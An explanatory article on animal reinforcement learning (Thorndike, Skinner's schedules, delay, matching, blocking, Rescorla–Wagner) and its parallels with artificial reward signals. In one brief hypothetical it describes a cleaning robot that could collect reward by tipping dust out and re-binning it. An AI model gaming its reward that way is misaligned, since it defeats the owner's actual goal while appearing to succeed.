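# Animal reinforcement and hardwired rewards: pain, hunger and pleasure as models for artificial reward signals

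## What it means for a reward to be hardwired

A hardwired reward is a consequence whose value evolution fixed in an animal, or a designer fixed in a machine, before the individual learned anything. Food, for example, is already good to a hungry rat on its first day in a laboratory. Animals, people and some computer programs learn from the consequences of their actions. An animal tends to repeat an action that brings food and to stop one that brings a burn. This kind of learning has to start from hardwired rewards, because a consequence can only teach a learner that already treats it as good or bad.

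In the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2010), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig treat reward as part of what an agent perceives, and argue that the agent must be "hardwired" to recognise that part as reward rather than as ordinary sensory input. They add that animals seem to be wired the same way, with pain and hunger as negative rewards and pleasure and food intake as positive ones.

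The first half of this is close to a point of logic. A robot might have three wires that carry numbers into its controller, one from a thermometer, one from a camera and one for the reward. A 7 on the reward wire is no better in itself than a 7 on the thermometer wire. It is a reward only because the program uses it to make the robot repeat whatever it did just before. The half about animals is an empirical claim, and the hedge "seem" is appropriate because people had to find out which events act as rewards from birth and how firmly this is fixed.

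### Conditioning and reinforcers

Psychologists have studied reinforcement in animals with two kinds of experiment. In classical conditioning, the experimenter pairs a neutral signal with an event that already matters to the animal. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov gave dogs a signal and then food, and in time the dogs salivated at the signal alone. In instrumental conditioning, the event depends on what the animal does. The textbook chapter *Operant Conditioning: Reinforcements from the Environment* distinguishes the two by who controls the food. Pavlov's dogs were fed whether or not they salivated, while the animals that the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut in boxes got food only after they worked the latch. Instrumental conditioning is also called operant conditioning. Both names date from the 1930s, according to another textbook chapter, *Operant Conditioning*, although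 the research is decades older.

A reinforcer is an event that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. Psychologists distinguish "reinforcement" from the everyday word "reward" because reinforcement is defined entirely by its effect. The encyclopedia entry *Reinforcement* notes that a person can deliver a reward without any evidence that it changes behaviour. If a teacher praises a pupil for answering a question and the pupil never raises a hand again, the praise was a punishment, whatever the teacher intended. Calling a reinforcer hardwired adds the claim that it would have had its effect without any earlier learning.

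Psychologists call a reinforcer "primary" if it strengthens behaviour without any training, as food, water and a comfortable temperature do. Some lists also include attention or other social signals. A secondary reinforcer, such as money for humans, works only because it has come to predict a primary one. In the laboratory, an experimenter can teach a rat to press a lever for food when a light is on, and then use the light to teach the rat to turn around when it hears a noise. The trained rat hears the noise, turns around, sees the light, presses the lever and gets the food. Only the food had any value to the rat at the start. A single primary reinforcer can support long chains of behaviour in this way, so an animal with few primary reinforcers may still work for many different things.

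### Two meanings of "negative"

A consequence can involve a pleasant event or an unpleasant one, and the behaviour can either bring the event on or take it away. That gives four combinations. Psychologists use "positive" for adding an event and "negative" for removing or preventing one, while "reinforcement" and "punishment" record whether the behaviour becomes more or less frequent. Here they are for a rat with a lever:

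| | Pressing the lever adds the event | Pressing the lever removes or prevents the event |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasant event** | Food arrives. The rat presses more: positive reinforcement | Food that was there disappears. The rat presses less: negative punishment |
| **Unpleasant event** | A shock arrives. The rat presses less: positive punishment | A shock stops or never comes. The rat presses more: negative reinforcement |

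Computer scientists routinely use "negative reinforcement" differently from psychologists. *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, a chapter that explains machine learning to general readers, describes a cleaning robot that receives negative reinforcement for throwing household items in the bin, and equates negative reinforcement with punishment. A psychologist would agree that the robot is being punished but would not call this negative reinforcement. Programmers use "negative" to mean that the reward is a number below zero. A reward of −5 after an action makes that action less likely, so it belongs in the lower left cell of the table, which psychologists call positive punishment.

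Negative reinforcement takes a different form in a machine. Suppose a robot receives −1 at every moment while its motor overheats, and 0 once it has switched the motor off. The 0 strengthens the action of switching it off because the alternative was to keep receiving −1.

### Six decades, or rather more

Russell and Norvig remark in the same passage that animal psychologists had studied reinforcement carefully for over 60 years. That is true but modest, since Thorndike's experiments were 112 years old when the third edition appeared. *The Basic Findings In Instrumental/Operant Conditioning* credits Thorndike with the first truly careful observations of complex learning in animals, and sets that account against the rival one of John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, the school that wanted psychology to confine itself to observable behaviour. The main dates up to the early 1970s are these:

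- 1898: Edward Thorndike, cats in puzzle boxes
- 1913: John B. Watson, the behaviourist manifesto
- 1927: Ivan Pavlov, conditioned reflexes (in English translation)
- 1938: B. F. Skinner, operant behaviour
- 1943: Clark Hull, drives
- 1947: O. H. Mowrer, avoidance learning
- 1948: Edward Tolman, mental maps in rats
- 1954: James Olds and Peter Milner, electrical stimulation of the brain as reward
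- 1961: Keller and Marian Breland, instinct interfering with training
- 1966: John Garcia and Robert Koelling, learned aversion to tastes
- 1969: Leon Kamin, signals that fail to teach
- 1972: Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, a mathematical model of conditioning

Computer science took up reinforcement in the late 1940s, with Alan Turing's proposals, and borrowed vocabulary from animal psychology. Barto points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that animal psychologists use the term "reinforcement" but not "reinforcement learning". The longer phrase is used in artificial intelligence and engineering for both a type of problem and the algorithms that solve it.

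### The artificial learner

At each moment the learner is in some state, which is everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes an action, then receives a single number, the reward signal, and enters a new state. The reward function is the rule that produces the number. The learner's policy is how it chooses an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

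A learning program cannot consult its reward function. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes the standard set-up, in which the learner starts with lists of possible states and actions and has to discover by trial what the actions do and which of them are rewarded. A reward can therefore be hardwired without the learner knowing how to get it. A newborn animal is in the same position if sugar will taste good to it but it does not yet know where to find any.

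In one of that textbook's examples, an agent moves about a grid of 25 squares. Prizes appear in the corners from time to time, monsters appear on certain squares, and there is a repair station. A monster that lands on the agent damages it, and if a second monster lands on it before it has visited the repair station, it receives a negative reward. With 25 positions, two conditions (damaged or undamaged) and five possibilities for the prize (one of four corners, or none), there are 250 states. The learner has no concept of damage, so these states are just 250 meaningless labels to it. Because the first injury carries no penalty, the repair station seems useless until the agent has been penalized enough times to learn that some states tend to end badly. An animal would know from the pain of the first injury that damage is bad, but the designer of this game left out pain, so the agent has to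 learn this slowly.

Learning from rewards is harder when they are delayed. Watkins, in *Reinforcement Learning*, considers a rat on its way to a cup of food. Halfway there it has received nothing, and the early part of the journey is often unpleasant, so why does it not learn that going halfway is worthless and stop setting out? When a reward or punishment does arrive, the animal may have done many other things since the action responsible, as when a dog's owner comes home to a mess and says "bad dog".

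The formal answer is to make the learner's objective the sum of all future rewards and not the next one alone. Most versions give later rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The reward for the next step is r₁, the reward for the step after it is r₂, and so on, and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its weight. *Foundations of Computational Agents* interprets a discount of 0.9 as a one in ten chance, at each step, that the game stops and no further reward comes.

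Now give Watkins's rat some numbers. The food is three steps away. The first step crosses a cold, wet patch of floor (reward −1), the second crosses dry floor (0) and the third reaches the food (+10). There is also a crumb at the starting point, worth +2, and eating it ends the trial. The discounted sum for the walk is

−1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 10) = 7.1

against 2 for the crumb. A learner that looked only at the next reward would compare −1 with 2 and never leave. With the whole sum in view it walks. The discount matters, though: at γ = 0.5 the walk is worth −1 + 0 + 2.5 = 1.5, and the crumb wins.

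The same arithmetic gives a figure for every point on the route. One step from the food, the reward still to come is 10. Two steps away it is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A value function is a table or formula that assigns such a figure to each state. It answers Watkins's question, because the rat at the halfway point has collected nothing but discomfort and yet is in a state worth 9. The learner has to estimate these values from experience, correcting its predictions as rewards turn out better or worse than expected. Once the estimates are good, it can move to whichever neighbouring state has the highest value, without thinking several steps ahead. If it cannot tell where its actions lead, it learns a value for each action directly. The reward function is hardwired, while the values are learned and play roughly the part that secondary reinforcers play for an animal.

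The formula also shows that the minus sign means little by itself. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, adding 3 to every reward raises the value of every policy by 30 and doesn't change which is best. Punishments can therefore become small rewards without changing the learner's behavior. This no longer holds when the learner can end the trial early. If we subtract 4 from every reward in the rat's corridor, the walk comes to −5 − 3.6 + 4.86 = −3.74 and the crumb to −2, so the rat now takes the crumb, which ends the trial sooner. In both cases zero is only a point on a scale, but an animal in pain does not seem to be merely at the low end of one. One real doubt about the comparison is how far a single number can represent both pain and pleasure.

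Animals also differ from the standard picture of reinforcement learning in where the reward comes from. Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show the environment sending the agent a numerical reward. An animal's environment provides something like a food pellet, and the animal's own body converts it into the signal that drives learning. To fit an animal to the diagram, the "agent" has to be only the part of the animal that learns, and the tongue, the gut and much of the brain have to count as its environment. The hardwiring is then inside the animal but outside the part that learns.

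### Three questions about one word

In ordinary speech, "reward" can mean the signal that trains the learner, the good feeling, or the benefit the signal exists to produce. The textbook's list of pain, hunger, pleasure and food intake mixes these meanings. Food intake is an event that an experimenter can schedule. Hunger is a bodily condition that may last for hours. Pain and pleasure, in the usual sense, are experiences. To avoid confusion later, it helps to ask separately what signal trains the learner, what the learner feels, if anything, and what the signal is for.

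The signal that trains a machine is easy to find because it is a number in the code. Finding the equivalent in an animal takes physiological research. The best-known candidate is a pattern of activity in cells that release dopamine, which seems to track errors in the prediction of reward more than reward itself.

The formal theory of reward does not cover feeling. In *Reinforcement learning*, Woergoetter and Porr state that they use "reward" neutrally, for a number that encodes success, with no pleasure implied. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* uses its terms much more freely. It defines frustration as the shortfall between expected and obtained reward, extends the idea to any bad news about future reward, and then describes a cleaning robot that meets a locked door as suffering. The robot is frustrated under this definition, but the definition requires only a subtraction, which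 can take place without anyone feeling it. Experiments on animals and people are needed to find out whether such a quantity accompanies suffering in creatures that can suffer. The chapter itself separates dopamine from the feeling of pleasure, which it attributes mainly to opioids.

The formula for a reward does not include its purpose. A cleaning robot might be rewarded each time it puts dust in the bin because its owner wants a clean building, but it would earn just as much reward by tipping the dust out and binning it again. Sweetness presumably rewards an animal because sweet things in the wild usually contain energy, but saccharin is sweet and contains none. We can ask the robot's designer what the reward was meant to achieve, whereas biologists have to infer the purpose of an animal's reward from how it affected the survival and reproduction of the animal's ancestors.

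## What reward does to an animal's behaviour

Thorndike timed how long hungry cats took to escape from his puzzle boxes and reach food outside. In box A, a string connected the bolt on the door to a wire loop six inches above the floor, so a cat could free itself by clawing the loop, biting it or rubbing against it in the right way. Most cats began by squeezing at gaps, biting the bars and clawing at whatever they could reach, often for eight or ten minutes without a break. Eventually they caught the loop by accident. *Animal Intelligence* (1898) lists the times of cat number 12 over 24 trials in this box. Its first four escapes took 160, 30, 90 and 60 seconds, and its last four took 8, 6, 6 and 7.

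Thorndike thought that the useless movements gradually died out while the successful one was "stamped in by the resulting pleasure". On this account, the cat didn't need to understand the string. In another box, Thorndike let the cat out whenever it licked itself, so there was nothing to understand. The cats soon learned to start licking when he pushed them in. Some boxes took longer to learn than others. In the easiest ones, a single success was nearly enough, but in some of the harder ones, a few cats never got out by themselves.

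Edward Thorndike set out a general rule, the law of effect, in full in his 1911 book *Animal Intelligence*. When an animal makes several responses in the same situation, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with that situation and more likely to recur in it. Discomfort that closely follows a response weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change.

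The law of effect is about how often a response occurs. Cat 12's behaviour also became more uniform, but *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether reward always does this. In some experiments the variants disappear, and in others even a dominant behaviour keeps rising and falling in frequency.

### The lever box and shaping

B. F. Skinner's apparatus of the 1930s let an animal respond repeatedly without being handled between responses. When a rat in a small box pressed a lever, a dispenser dropped a food pellet into a tray, and the rat was then free to press again. Skinner could therefore measure how often an animal responded over many hours, whereas Thorndike, who had to put the cat back after every escape, had measured how long it took to respond once.

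Skinner's rats learned much faster than Thorndike's cats. Of 78 rats, three pressed the lever so rarely that they learned nothing in three hours. Twenty of the others reached nearly their top rate after a single pellet. The slowest needed four pellets. It waited 51½ minutes after the first, 47½ after the second and 25 after the third, but then made each of its next six presses within 43 seconds of the last. Preparation probably explains much of the difference from the cats. Skinner had already taught the rats that the sound of the dispenser meant food in the tray, so each press had an immediate result that they recognised. Even untrained rats also press a lever between one and ten times an hour.

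An experimenter cannot reward an act that the animal never performs. Skinner got round this by shaping, which means rewarding successive approximations to the act. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of a box, the experimenter first gives it food for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving towards it, then for standing closer and closer, then for moving its head forward, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. A hungry pigeon that is used to the box usually learns to peck the spot in two or three minutes.

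Skinner described the principle of shaping in the 1930s, but according to Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, he first shaped an animal by hand in 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill. Skinner taught a pigeon to knock a small wooden ball at toy bowling pins. In *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Peterson describes how *Look* magazine challenged Skinner in 1952 to make a dog run up a wall. Skinner rewarded higher and higher jumps with the photographer's flash followed by a cube of beef, and the dog was running up the wall within twenty minutes. Peterson adds that Skinner was lucky to be given a Dalmatian, since Dalmatians jump readily. Shaping builds on what an animal already tends to do, and some training fails for that reason.

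### Four schedules

Outside the laboratory, few acts are rewarded every time. Skinner and his colleague Charles Ferster studied what happens when only some responses are rewarded, under a rule they called a schedule. Interval schedules depend on the time elapsed, and ratio schedules depend on the number of responses. Skinner describes the results in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957).

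| Schedule | What earns the reward | What the animal does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time, such as 10 minutes | Stops after each reward, then responds faster and faster until the next |
| Variable interval | The first response after a time that varies around an average, such as 3 minutes | Responds at a steady, moderate rate |
| Fixed ratio | Every nth response, such as every 210th | Pauses after each reward, then responds fast until the next |
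| Variable ratio | A response after a number that varies around an average | Responds very fast, with few pauses |

Gambling machines use a variable-ratio schedule. Pigeons on this schedule can peck five times a second for hours, and Skinner notes that animals on it will keep working even when the food they get provides less energy than they use.

A counter produces faster responding than a timer because the two reward responses at different moments. With a timer, a reward becomes more likely the longer the animal pauses, so the rewarded response has often followed a pause. With a counter, pausing doesn't make a reward more likely, and the rewarded response tends to come in the middle of a burst. Ferster and Skinner tested this explanation on pigeons working on a variable-interval schedule. When they rewarded only pecks that followed a pause of about three seconds, the pecking rate fell at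 once, and when they rewarded only pecks within rapid bursts, it rose at once.

Animals can work more than they need to for food, or earn less of it than they could. On a ten-minute fixed-interval schedule, a pigeon could earn each reward with a single peck once the ten minutes are up, but it makes many more. One of Skinner's pigeons got food only for a peck that came at least three minutes after the previous one, so each early peck restarted the wait. In 143 hours it could have earned about 2,860 rewards, but it earned about 250. A hungrier pigeon pecks faster, which made waiting harder, so the schedule could drive the bird towards starvation.

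### When the reward stops

If the food stops coming, the behaviour eventually fades, which psychologists call extinction. Extinction usually takes longer in an animal that has been getting food only some of the time. This is surprising if rewards stamp behaviour in, because that animal has had fewer rewards for the same number of responses. One of Skinner's pigeons had worked up to 900 pecks per reward when he disconnected the food. It made 73,000 pecks in the next four and a half hours, or about four and a half a second. That is a little less extraordinary given that the pigeon missed only about 81 rewards in that time.

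By contrast, a simple artificial learner would give up sooner after occasional reward than after constant reward. Suppose it estimates the value of a response, moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, and gives up when the estimate falls below 0.1. If every response has earned a reward of 1, the estimate is about 1, and the learner gives up after 22 unrewarded responses in a row. If only one response in four has earned that reward, the estimate is about 0.25, and the learner gives up after 9.

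Animals often persist longer after reward stops if they had been rewarded only intermittently. There are two main explanations. An animal used to long gaps between rewards may take longer to notice that they have stopped, or it may have learned to carry on despite disappointment because food often followed. *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates* (Papini, 2014) describes an exception in which rats persist longer after *continuous* reward when the behaviour is approaching and drinking sugar solution.

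### Delay

To illustrate the importance of timing, Thorndike imagined four boxes that open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. He expected a cat to learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never to learn in the last.

Experiments confirm that delaying a reward slows learning, though the delay an animal can tolerate varies with the task. In 1948 G. Robert Grice trained rats to choose between a black alley and a white one, and held them in a grey compartment before they could reach the food. A delay of a few seconds slowed learning severely, and with ten seconds some rats never learned. They did better when the place where they ate was the same colour as the correct alley, because that colour had come to predict food and they saw it as soon as they chose correctly. The sound of Skinner's dispenser helps in the same way when food is delayed. Rats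 can learn to press a lever despite longer delays. Kennon Lattal and Suzanne Gleeson reported in 1990 that rats learned to do so without any shaping when the food came 30 seconds late and nothing signalled that it was coming.

Delay also matters to animals that already know what each option brings. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green (1972) let pigeons choose between two seconds' access to grain immediately and four seconds' access after a four-second wait. The pigeons took the smaller reward. When the experimenters made them choose well in advance, so that both rewards were further off, the birds switched to the larger one. A formula that James Mazur fitted to pigeons' choices in the 1980s reproduces this:

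V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the present value of a reward, A its amount, D the delay and k a measure of the animal's impatience. With k = 1 per second, the small reward is worth 2/1 = 2 and the large one 4/5 = 0.8. If both are delayed by ten more seconds, the values become 2/11 = 0.18 and 4/15 = 0.27, so the preference reverses. This cannot happen with the discount factor γ of the standard artificial learner, because ten more seconds multiply both values by the same number.

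### When the reward changes size

Leo Crespi found in 1942 that how fast an animal works depends on the reward it used to get as well as the one it is getting now. His rats ran down a 20-foot runway for different amounts of food, and then he gave them all the same middling amount. Rats that had been getting much more slowed down until they were slower than rats that had always got the middling amount, while rats that had been getting very little sped up until they were faster than that group.

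Crespi called these results "depression" and "elation". *Effects of Amount of Postshift Training on Resistance to Extinction* explains that both are defined by comparison with animals whose reward has not changed. Any learner should slow down when its reward is cut, but it is odd for it to become slower than an animal that always received the smaller reward. Other experimenters had more trouble reproducing the overshoot (elation) than the undershoot (depression). One difficulty is that a rat on a large reward may already be running about as fast as it can.

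The rats slowed down abruptly, which is also hard to explain if reward only strengthens habits, because a habit built up over many runs should weaken gradually. Clark Hull, who explained reward as the reduction of bodily drives, eventually had to add a separate term to his theory for the motivating effect of the expected reward.

The undershoot seems to involve emotion, at least in mammals. Rats release more stress hormone when a strong sugar solution is replaced with a weak one, and anti-anxiety drugs can reduce the effect. In a 1928 experiment, monkeys that had been working for banana found lettuce instead. They searched for the missing banana, refused the lettuce, which they would ordinarily eat, and became hostile toward the experimenter. A shortfall in reward therefore seems to be more than a numerical decrease for these animals, although their hormones and behaviour don't prove what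 they feel.

Papini finds the evidence for emotion in other vertebrates sparse and inconsistent. Goldfish moved to a worse reward adjust gradually or not at all, even though they can clearly tell the rewards apart. Even rats are inconsistent. When rats running for sugar solution are switched to a worse one, their running speed drops only to that of rats that never had anything better, but they drink less of the solution than those rats do.

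### Choosing between two rewards

So far the animal has had one thing to do for food. Richard Herrnstein gave pigeons two keys, each on its own variable-interval schedule, and in 1961 reported a simple relation between the pecks and the rewards:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards the bird gets from them. Under this relation, called the matching law, the share of pecks on a key equals the share of rewards from it. If the left key gives a reward every 1.8 minutes on average and the right key every 9 minutes, the bird gets about 33.3 rewards an hour from the left and 6.7 from the right, so five-sixths of its rewards come from the left. A pigeon that makes 3,000 pecks an hour should therefore make 2,500 on the left and 500 on the right. In later experiments the split was often somewhat less extreme than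 the law predicts.

The pigeon doesn't peck only the better key because the other timer keeps running, and once a reward is due on that key it stays available until the bird collects it. A pigeon that never visited the right key would get 33.3 rewards an hour and miss the other 6.7. Matching is therefore close to the best policy here, but it isn't always. Herrnstein and Gene Heyman (1979) put one key on a variable interval and the other on a variable ratio, where the best plan is to work mostly on the ratio key and check the other now and then. The pigeons roughly matched, and got less food than they could have.

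In 1970 Herrnstein extended the idea to an animal with one lever, on the grounds that it always has something else to do, such as grooming or sniffing about. If we treat those activities as having rewards of their own, matching gives

B = kR / (R + R₀)

where k is the rate at which the animal would press if it did nothing else, R the rewards from pressing and R₀ the rewards from everything else, measured on the same scale. Take k = 100 presses a minute and R₀ = 20 an hour. Then 20 food rewards an hour produce 50 presses a minute, 60 produce 75, and 180 produce only 90. And if R₀ rises from 20 to 60 because the cage has become more interesting, the rat on 60 rewards an hour drops from 75 presses to 50, although the lever pays just what it did before. The strength of a reward depends on what else is available, which the law of effect in Thorndike's wording does not mention.

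### Strengthening or informing

Thorndike thought that reward strengthens the bond between a situation and a response. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst explains this view, no other bond forms. The reward is not itself part of what the animal learns, so the cat does not come to expect food. The rival view is that animals do learn about the reward, and the monkeys that went looking for their banana are evidence against Thorndike's account.

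Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik tested the role of reward in learning in 1930 with a maze of fourteen choice points, which hungry rats ran once a day. One group found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer errors. Another never found food and improved only a little. A third group found food only from day 11 onward, and the next day its errors fell to about the level of the rats that had found food every day. If reward strengthens correct turns, the third group should have started learning on day 11 and improved gradually.

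Tolman thought the rats had been learning the layout for ten days but had had no reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning. A defender of Thorndike can argue that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward, which fits the slight improvement of the unfed rats. The sudden drop in errors is harder to explain this way, because the food on day 11 came at the end of a run full of wrong turns and should have strengthened those along with the right ones. The experiment shows that animals can learn without the reward that later leads them to use what they have learned. It is weaker evidence about what controls a well-practised response.

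Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson approached that question in 1981 by changing the value of the reward after training. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and got another kind free. Away from the lever, the experimenters then made one of the two foods repulsive by following it with an injection that caused nausea. Finally, they gave the lever back but withheld all pellets. This was essential because rats that still earned pellets could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty.

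Rats that had learned to dislike the food they used to work for pressed the lever less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had been equally ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The rats that pressed less must have known which food the lever produced and combined that knowledge with their new dislike of it. Thorndike's idea that reward strengthens a bond between the lever and pressing it cannot explain this, because nothing had happened to weaken that bond.

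Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed when it depends on what the action leads to and on what that outcome is worth now. A habit is a response that the situation triggers whatever the outcome is currently worth. Rats show both kinds of behaviour. In a follow-up that Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less when the food lost its value, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Dickinson and his colleagues found in 1983 that training on an interval schedule produced habits more readily than training on a ratio schedule. Thorndike's account seems to fit rats fairly well after extended training, and Tolman's fits them earlier in training.

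Both kinds of control have close equivalents in machines. A program that stores a learned value for each action behaves like the overtrained rat, because making the food worthless somewhere else doesn't change the value it has stored for pressing the lever. A program that works out where its actions lead, then looks up what those outcomes are worth, can change its behaviour immediately.

### Is the law of effect circular?

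According to the law of effect, rewards strengthen behaviour. If a reward is simply whatever strengthens behaviour, the law is true by definition and uninformative. Thorndike saw that he needed another definition, so he called a state of affairs satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often does things to attain and preserve it. This helps a little, because we can observe what an animal seeks before we see what it learns. But seeking is also behaviour, and the animal may have learned it through reward too.

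Paul Meehl gave the best-known reply to the charge that the law of effect is circular in 1950. He argued that we can identify a reinforcer by its effect in one situation if we then predict its effect in another. For example, if food pellets make a rat press a lever more, we can predict that they will also teach it to turn left in a maze or pull a string. The rat could fail to learn, so the prediction is testable. Meehl separated a weak version of the law, which says that whatever reinforces one response will also reinforce others, from a strong version, which says that all strengthening of behaviour involves a reinforcer of this kind. Latent learning is a problem mainly for the strong version.

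This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't explain why some things are reinforcers and others are not. In 1959 David Premack proposed looking at activities instead of things. The more time an animal spends on an activity when it is free to choose, the more probable that activity is, and a more probable activity will reinforce a less probable one. In his experiment, children could play pinball or eat sweets. Those who preferred pinball ate more sweets when eating earned them a turn at the machine, and those who preferred sweets played more pinball when playing earned them sweets.

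In 1962 Premack showed that running and drinking can each reinforce the other in rats. Thirsty rats ran in a wheel to get water. Rats that had plenty of water but had been kept from the wheel drank more in order to run. This limits Meehl's answer, because water that reinforces running when a rat is thirsty may not do so once the rat has drunk enough.

William Timberlake and James Allison showed in 1974 that even Premack's rule was too narrow. They argued that an activity is reinforcing when the animal is getting less of it than it would take freely. Suppose a rat left to itself for an hour drinks for 300 seconds and runs for 100. By Premack's rule, running cannot reinforce drinking, because it is the less probable of the two. But if the rat has to drink for 30 seconds to earn every 5 seconds of running, its usual 300 seconds of drinking will earn it only 50 seconds in the wheel, half of what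 it would choose. The theory predicts that the rat will drink more than usual to make up the difference, and experiments have confirmed predictions of this kind.

Even food and water do not have a fixed value for an animal, so a list of hardwired rewards is incomplete unless it states when each one acts as a reward.

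## How animals learn to predict reward

A hungry chimpanzee will work for a grape without first learning that grapes are good, but a poker chip has no value to it at first. At Yale in the 1930s, John Wolfe taught six young chimpanzees that poker chips were worth working for by training them to put a chip into a slot machine that delivered one grape. According to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a six-year-old called Moos watched a single demonstration, picked up another chip from the floor and used it to get a grape.

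Wolfe then introduced a second machine with a heavy handle. At first each lift earned a grape. When he loaded the machine with chips instead, the chimpanzees worked just as readily, although they couldn't spend the chips until later. In one ten-minute session Moos lifted an 18-pound handle until he had 185 chips. In other sessions, when Wolfe gave him 30 chips before he started, Moos lifted the handle only 13 times.

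### Tokens that buy nothing

A token keeps its value only while the animal can exchange it for a reward. Wolfe threw brass slugs on the floor among the chips. The slugs fitted the slot but produced no grapes. The first time, the chimpanzees grabbed slugs and chips equally eagerly, but within a few days they left the slugs on the floor. They did no work when the handle machine gave them slugs.

Delay also made the chips less effective as rewards, though more for some chimpanzees than others. Moos and a female called Bimba would work for chips they couldn't spend until the next day. Another chimpanzee, Velt, stopped working if he had to hold his chips for an hour.

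The value of a token also depends on what the animal currently needs. DeFulio (2014) describes an experiment in which Wolfe deprived three chimpanzees of either food or water for 16 hours and let them choose between tokens for peanuts and tokens for water. All three generally chose the token for whatever they lacked.

Some writers thought that the chips showed symbolic thinking. Skinner was unconvinced and trained a rat to do much the same thing, as he recalls in chapter 21 of *Cumulative Record*. *Token reinforcement and resistance to change* (Thrailkill, 2013) reviews a 1967 experiment by Edward Malagodi in which rats pressed a lever for marbles that they could later exchange for food. The rats pressed in much the same patterns on ratio and interval schedules as rats working directly for food.

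It is less clear whether a token strengthens behaviour by itself or only signals that food is getting closer. Timothy Shahan and Christopher Podlesnik let pigeons peck a key to find out whether food was available on another key. The birds pecked faster when this information came more often. But when the experimenters fed them beforehand to disrupt the pecking, the extra information didn't make it more persistent, whereas extra food did. That favours the view that such signals only provide information about food. Thrailkill ran the same test with tokens, which were shapes the pigeons earned on a touchscreen, and found that more frequent tokens did make pecking slightly more persistent. He considers this weak support for the view that tokens strengthen behaviour.

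### Why pairing is not enough

The simplest explanation of how a chip gains value, that the animal experiences it together with food, is incomplete. Leon Kamin showed that an animal can experience a signal and an important event together many times and learn almost nothing about the signal. His experiments used electric shock, but Kamin (1967) reports in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* that a colleague, H. M. Jenkins, had obtained very similar results with pigeons working for food.

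Kamin's rats pressed a bar for food. Sometimes a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. A rat that expects a shock presses less, so Kamin measured fear by dividing presses during the signal by the total during the signal and the three minutes before it. If a rat pressed 40 times before the light and 10 times during it, the ratio was 10/50 = 0.20. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing. Each group had 8 to 20 rats.

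| Group | First stage | Second stage | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Noise and shock, 16 times | Noise, light and shock, 8 times | 0.45 |
| Control | No training | Noise, light and shock, 8 times | 0.05 |
| Noise only | Noise and shock, 24 times | None | 0.44 |

The light came before a shock eight times in both of the top two groups. The control rats became very afraid of it. The blocked rats were no more afraid of it than rats that had never experienced it with a shock, because their earlier training with the noise had blocked learning about the light.

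The blocked rats did notice the light, although Kamin had first supposed that they missed it because they were attending to the noise. In his data, 106 of 153 rats trained with the noise were less afraid when the light was first added than they had been of the noise alone, and only 17 were more afraid. Rats could also learn about the added light quickly when it predicted something new. After a single trial in which no shock followed the combination, they began treating it as safer than the noise.

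Kamin therefore proposed that an animal learns about a signal only when the event after it is surprising. The noise already predicted the shock perfectly, so the rats learned nothing about the light. To test this, he raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when he introduced the light. These rats did learn to fear the light, with a ratio of 0.14. Rats that had received 4 milliamps from the beginning still showed blocking (0.36), so the learning depended on the change in the shock and not just on its strength.

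Other experimenters have found blocking in several species, with food as well as shock, but it doesn't always appear. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments on rats and mice that failed to find it. *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) attributes these failures to the experiments' designs. In ten of the experiments, both the old and new signals were sounds, so fear or expectation could have spread from one to the other. In three others, the control animals had learned nothing about the new signal, so there was no learning to block. These are good objections, though they also show how easily blocking can disappear. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* found blocking to be robust in mice, but a visual signal needed prolonged training before it would block another.

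### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of surprise into a formula:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of a signal, roughly how much of the outcome the animal expects because of it, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. α (alpha) is how noticeable the signal is, and β (beta) is how fast this kind of outcome produces learning. Both lie between 0 and 1. λ (lambda) is the greatest strength that the outcome can support. It is larger for a large reward than for a small one, and 0 if nothing happens. ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present on that trial. The part in brackets is the surprise, which is what the animal got minus what it expected.

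Suppose that αβ is 0.3 and λ is 1. A noise that starts with no strength gains it like this:

| Trial | Expected | Surprise | Change | Strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

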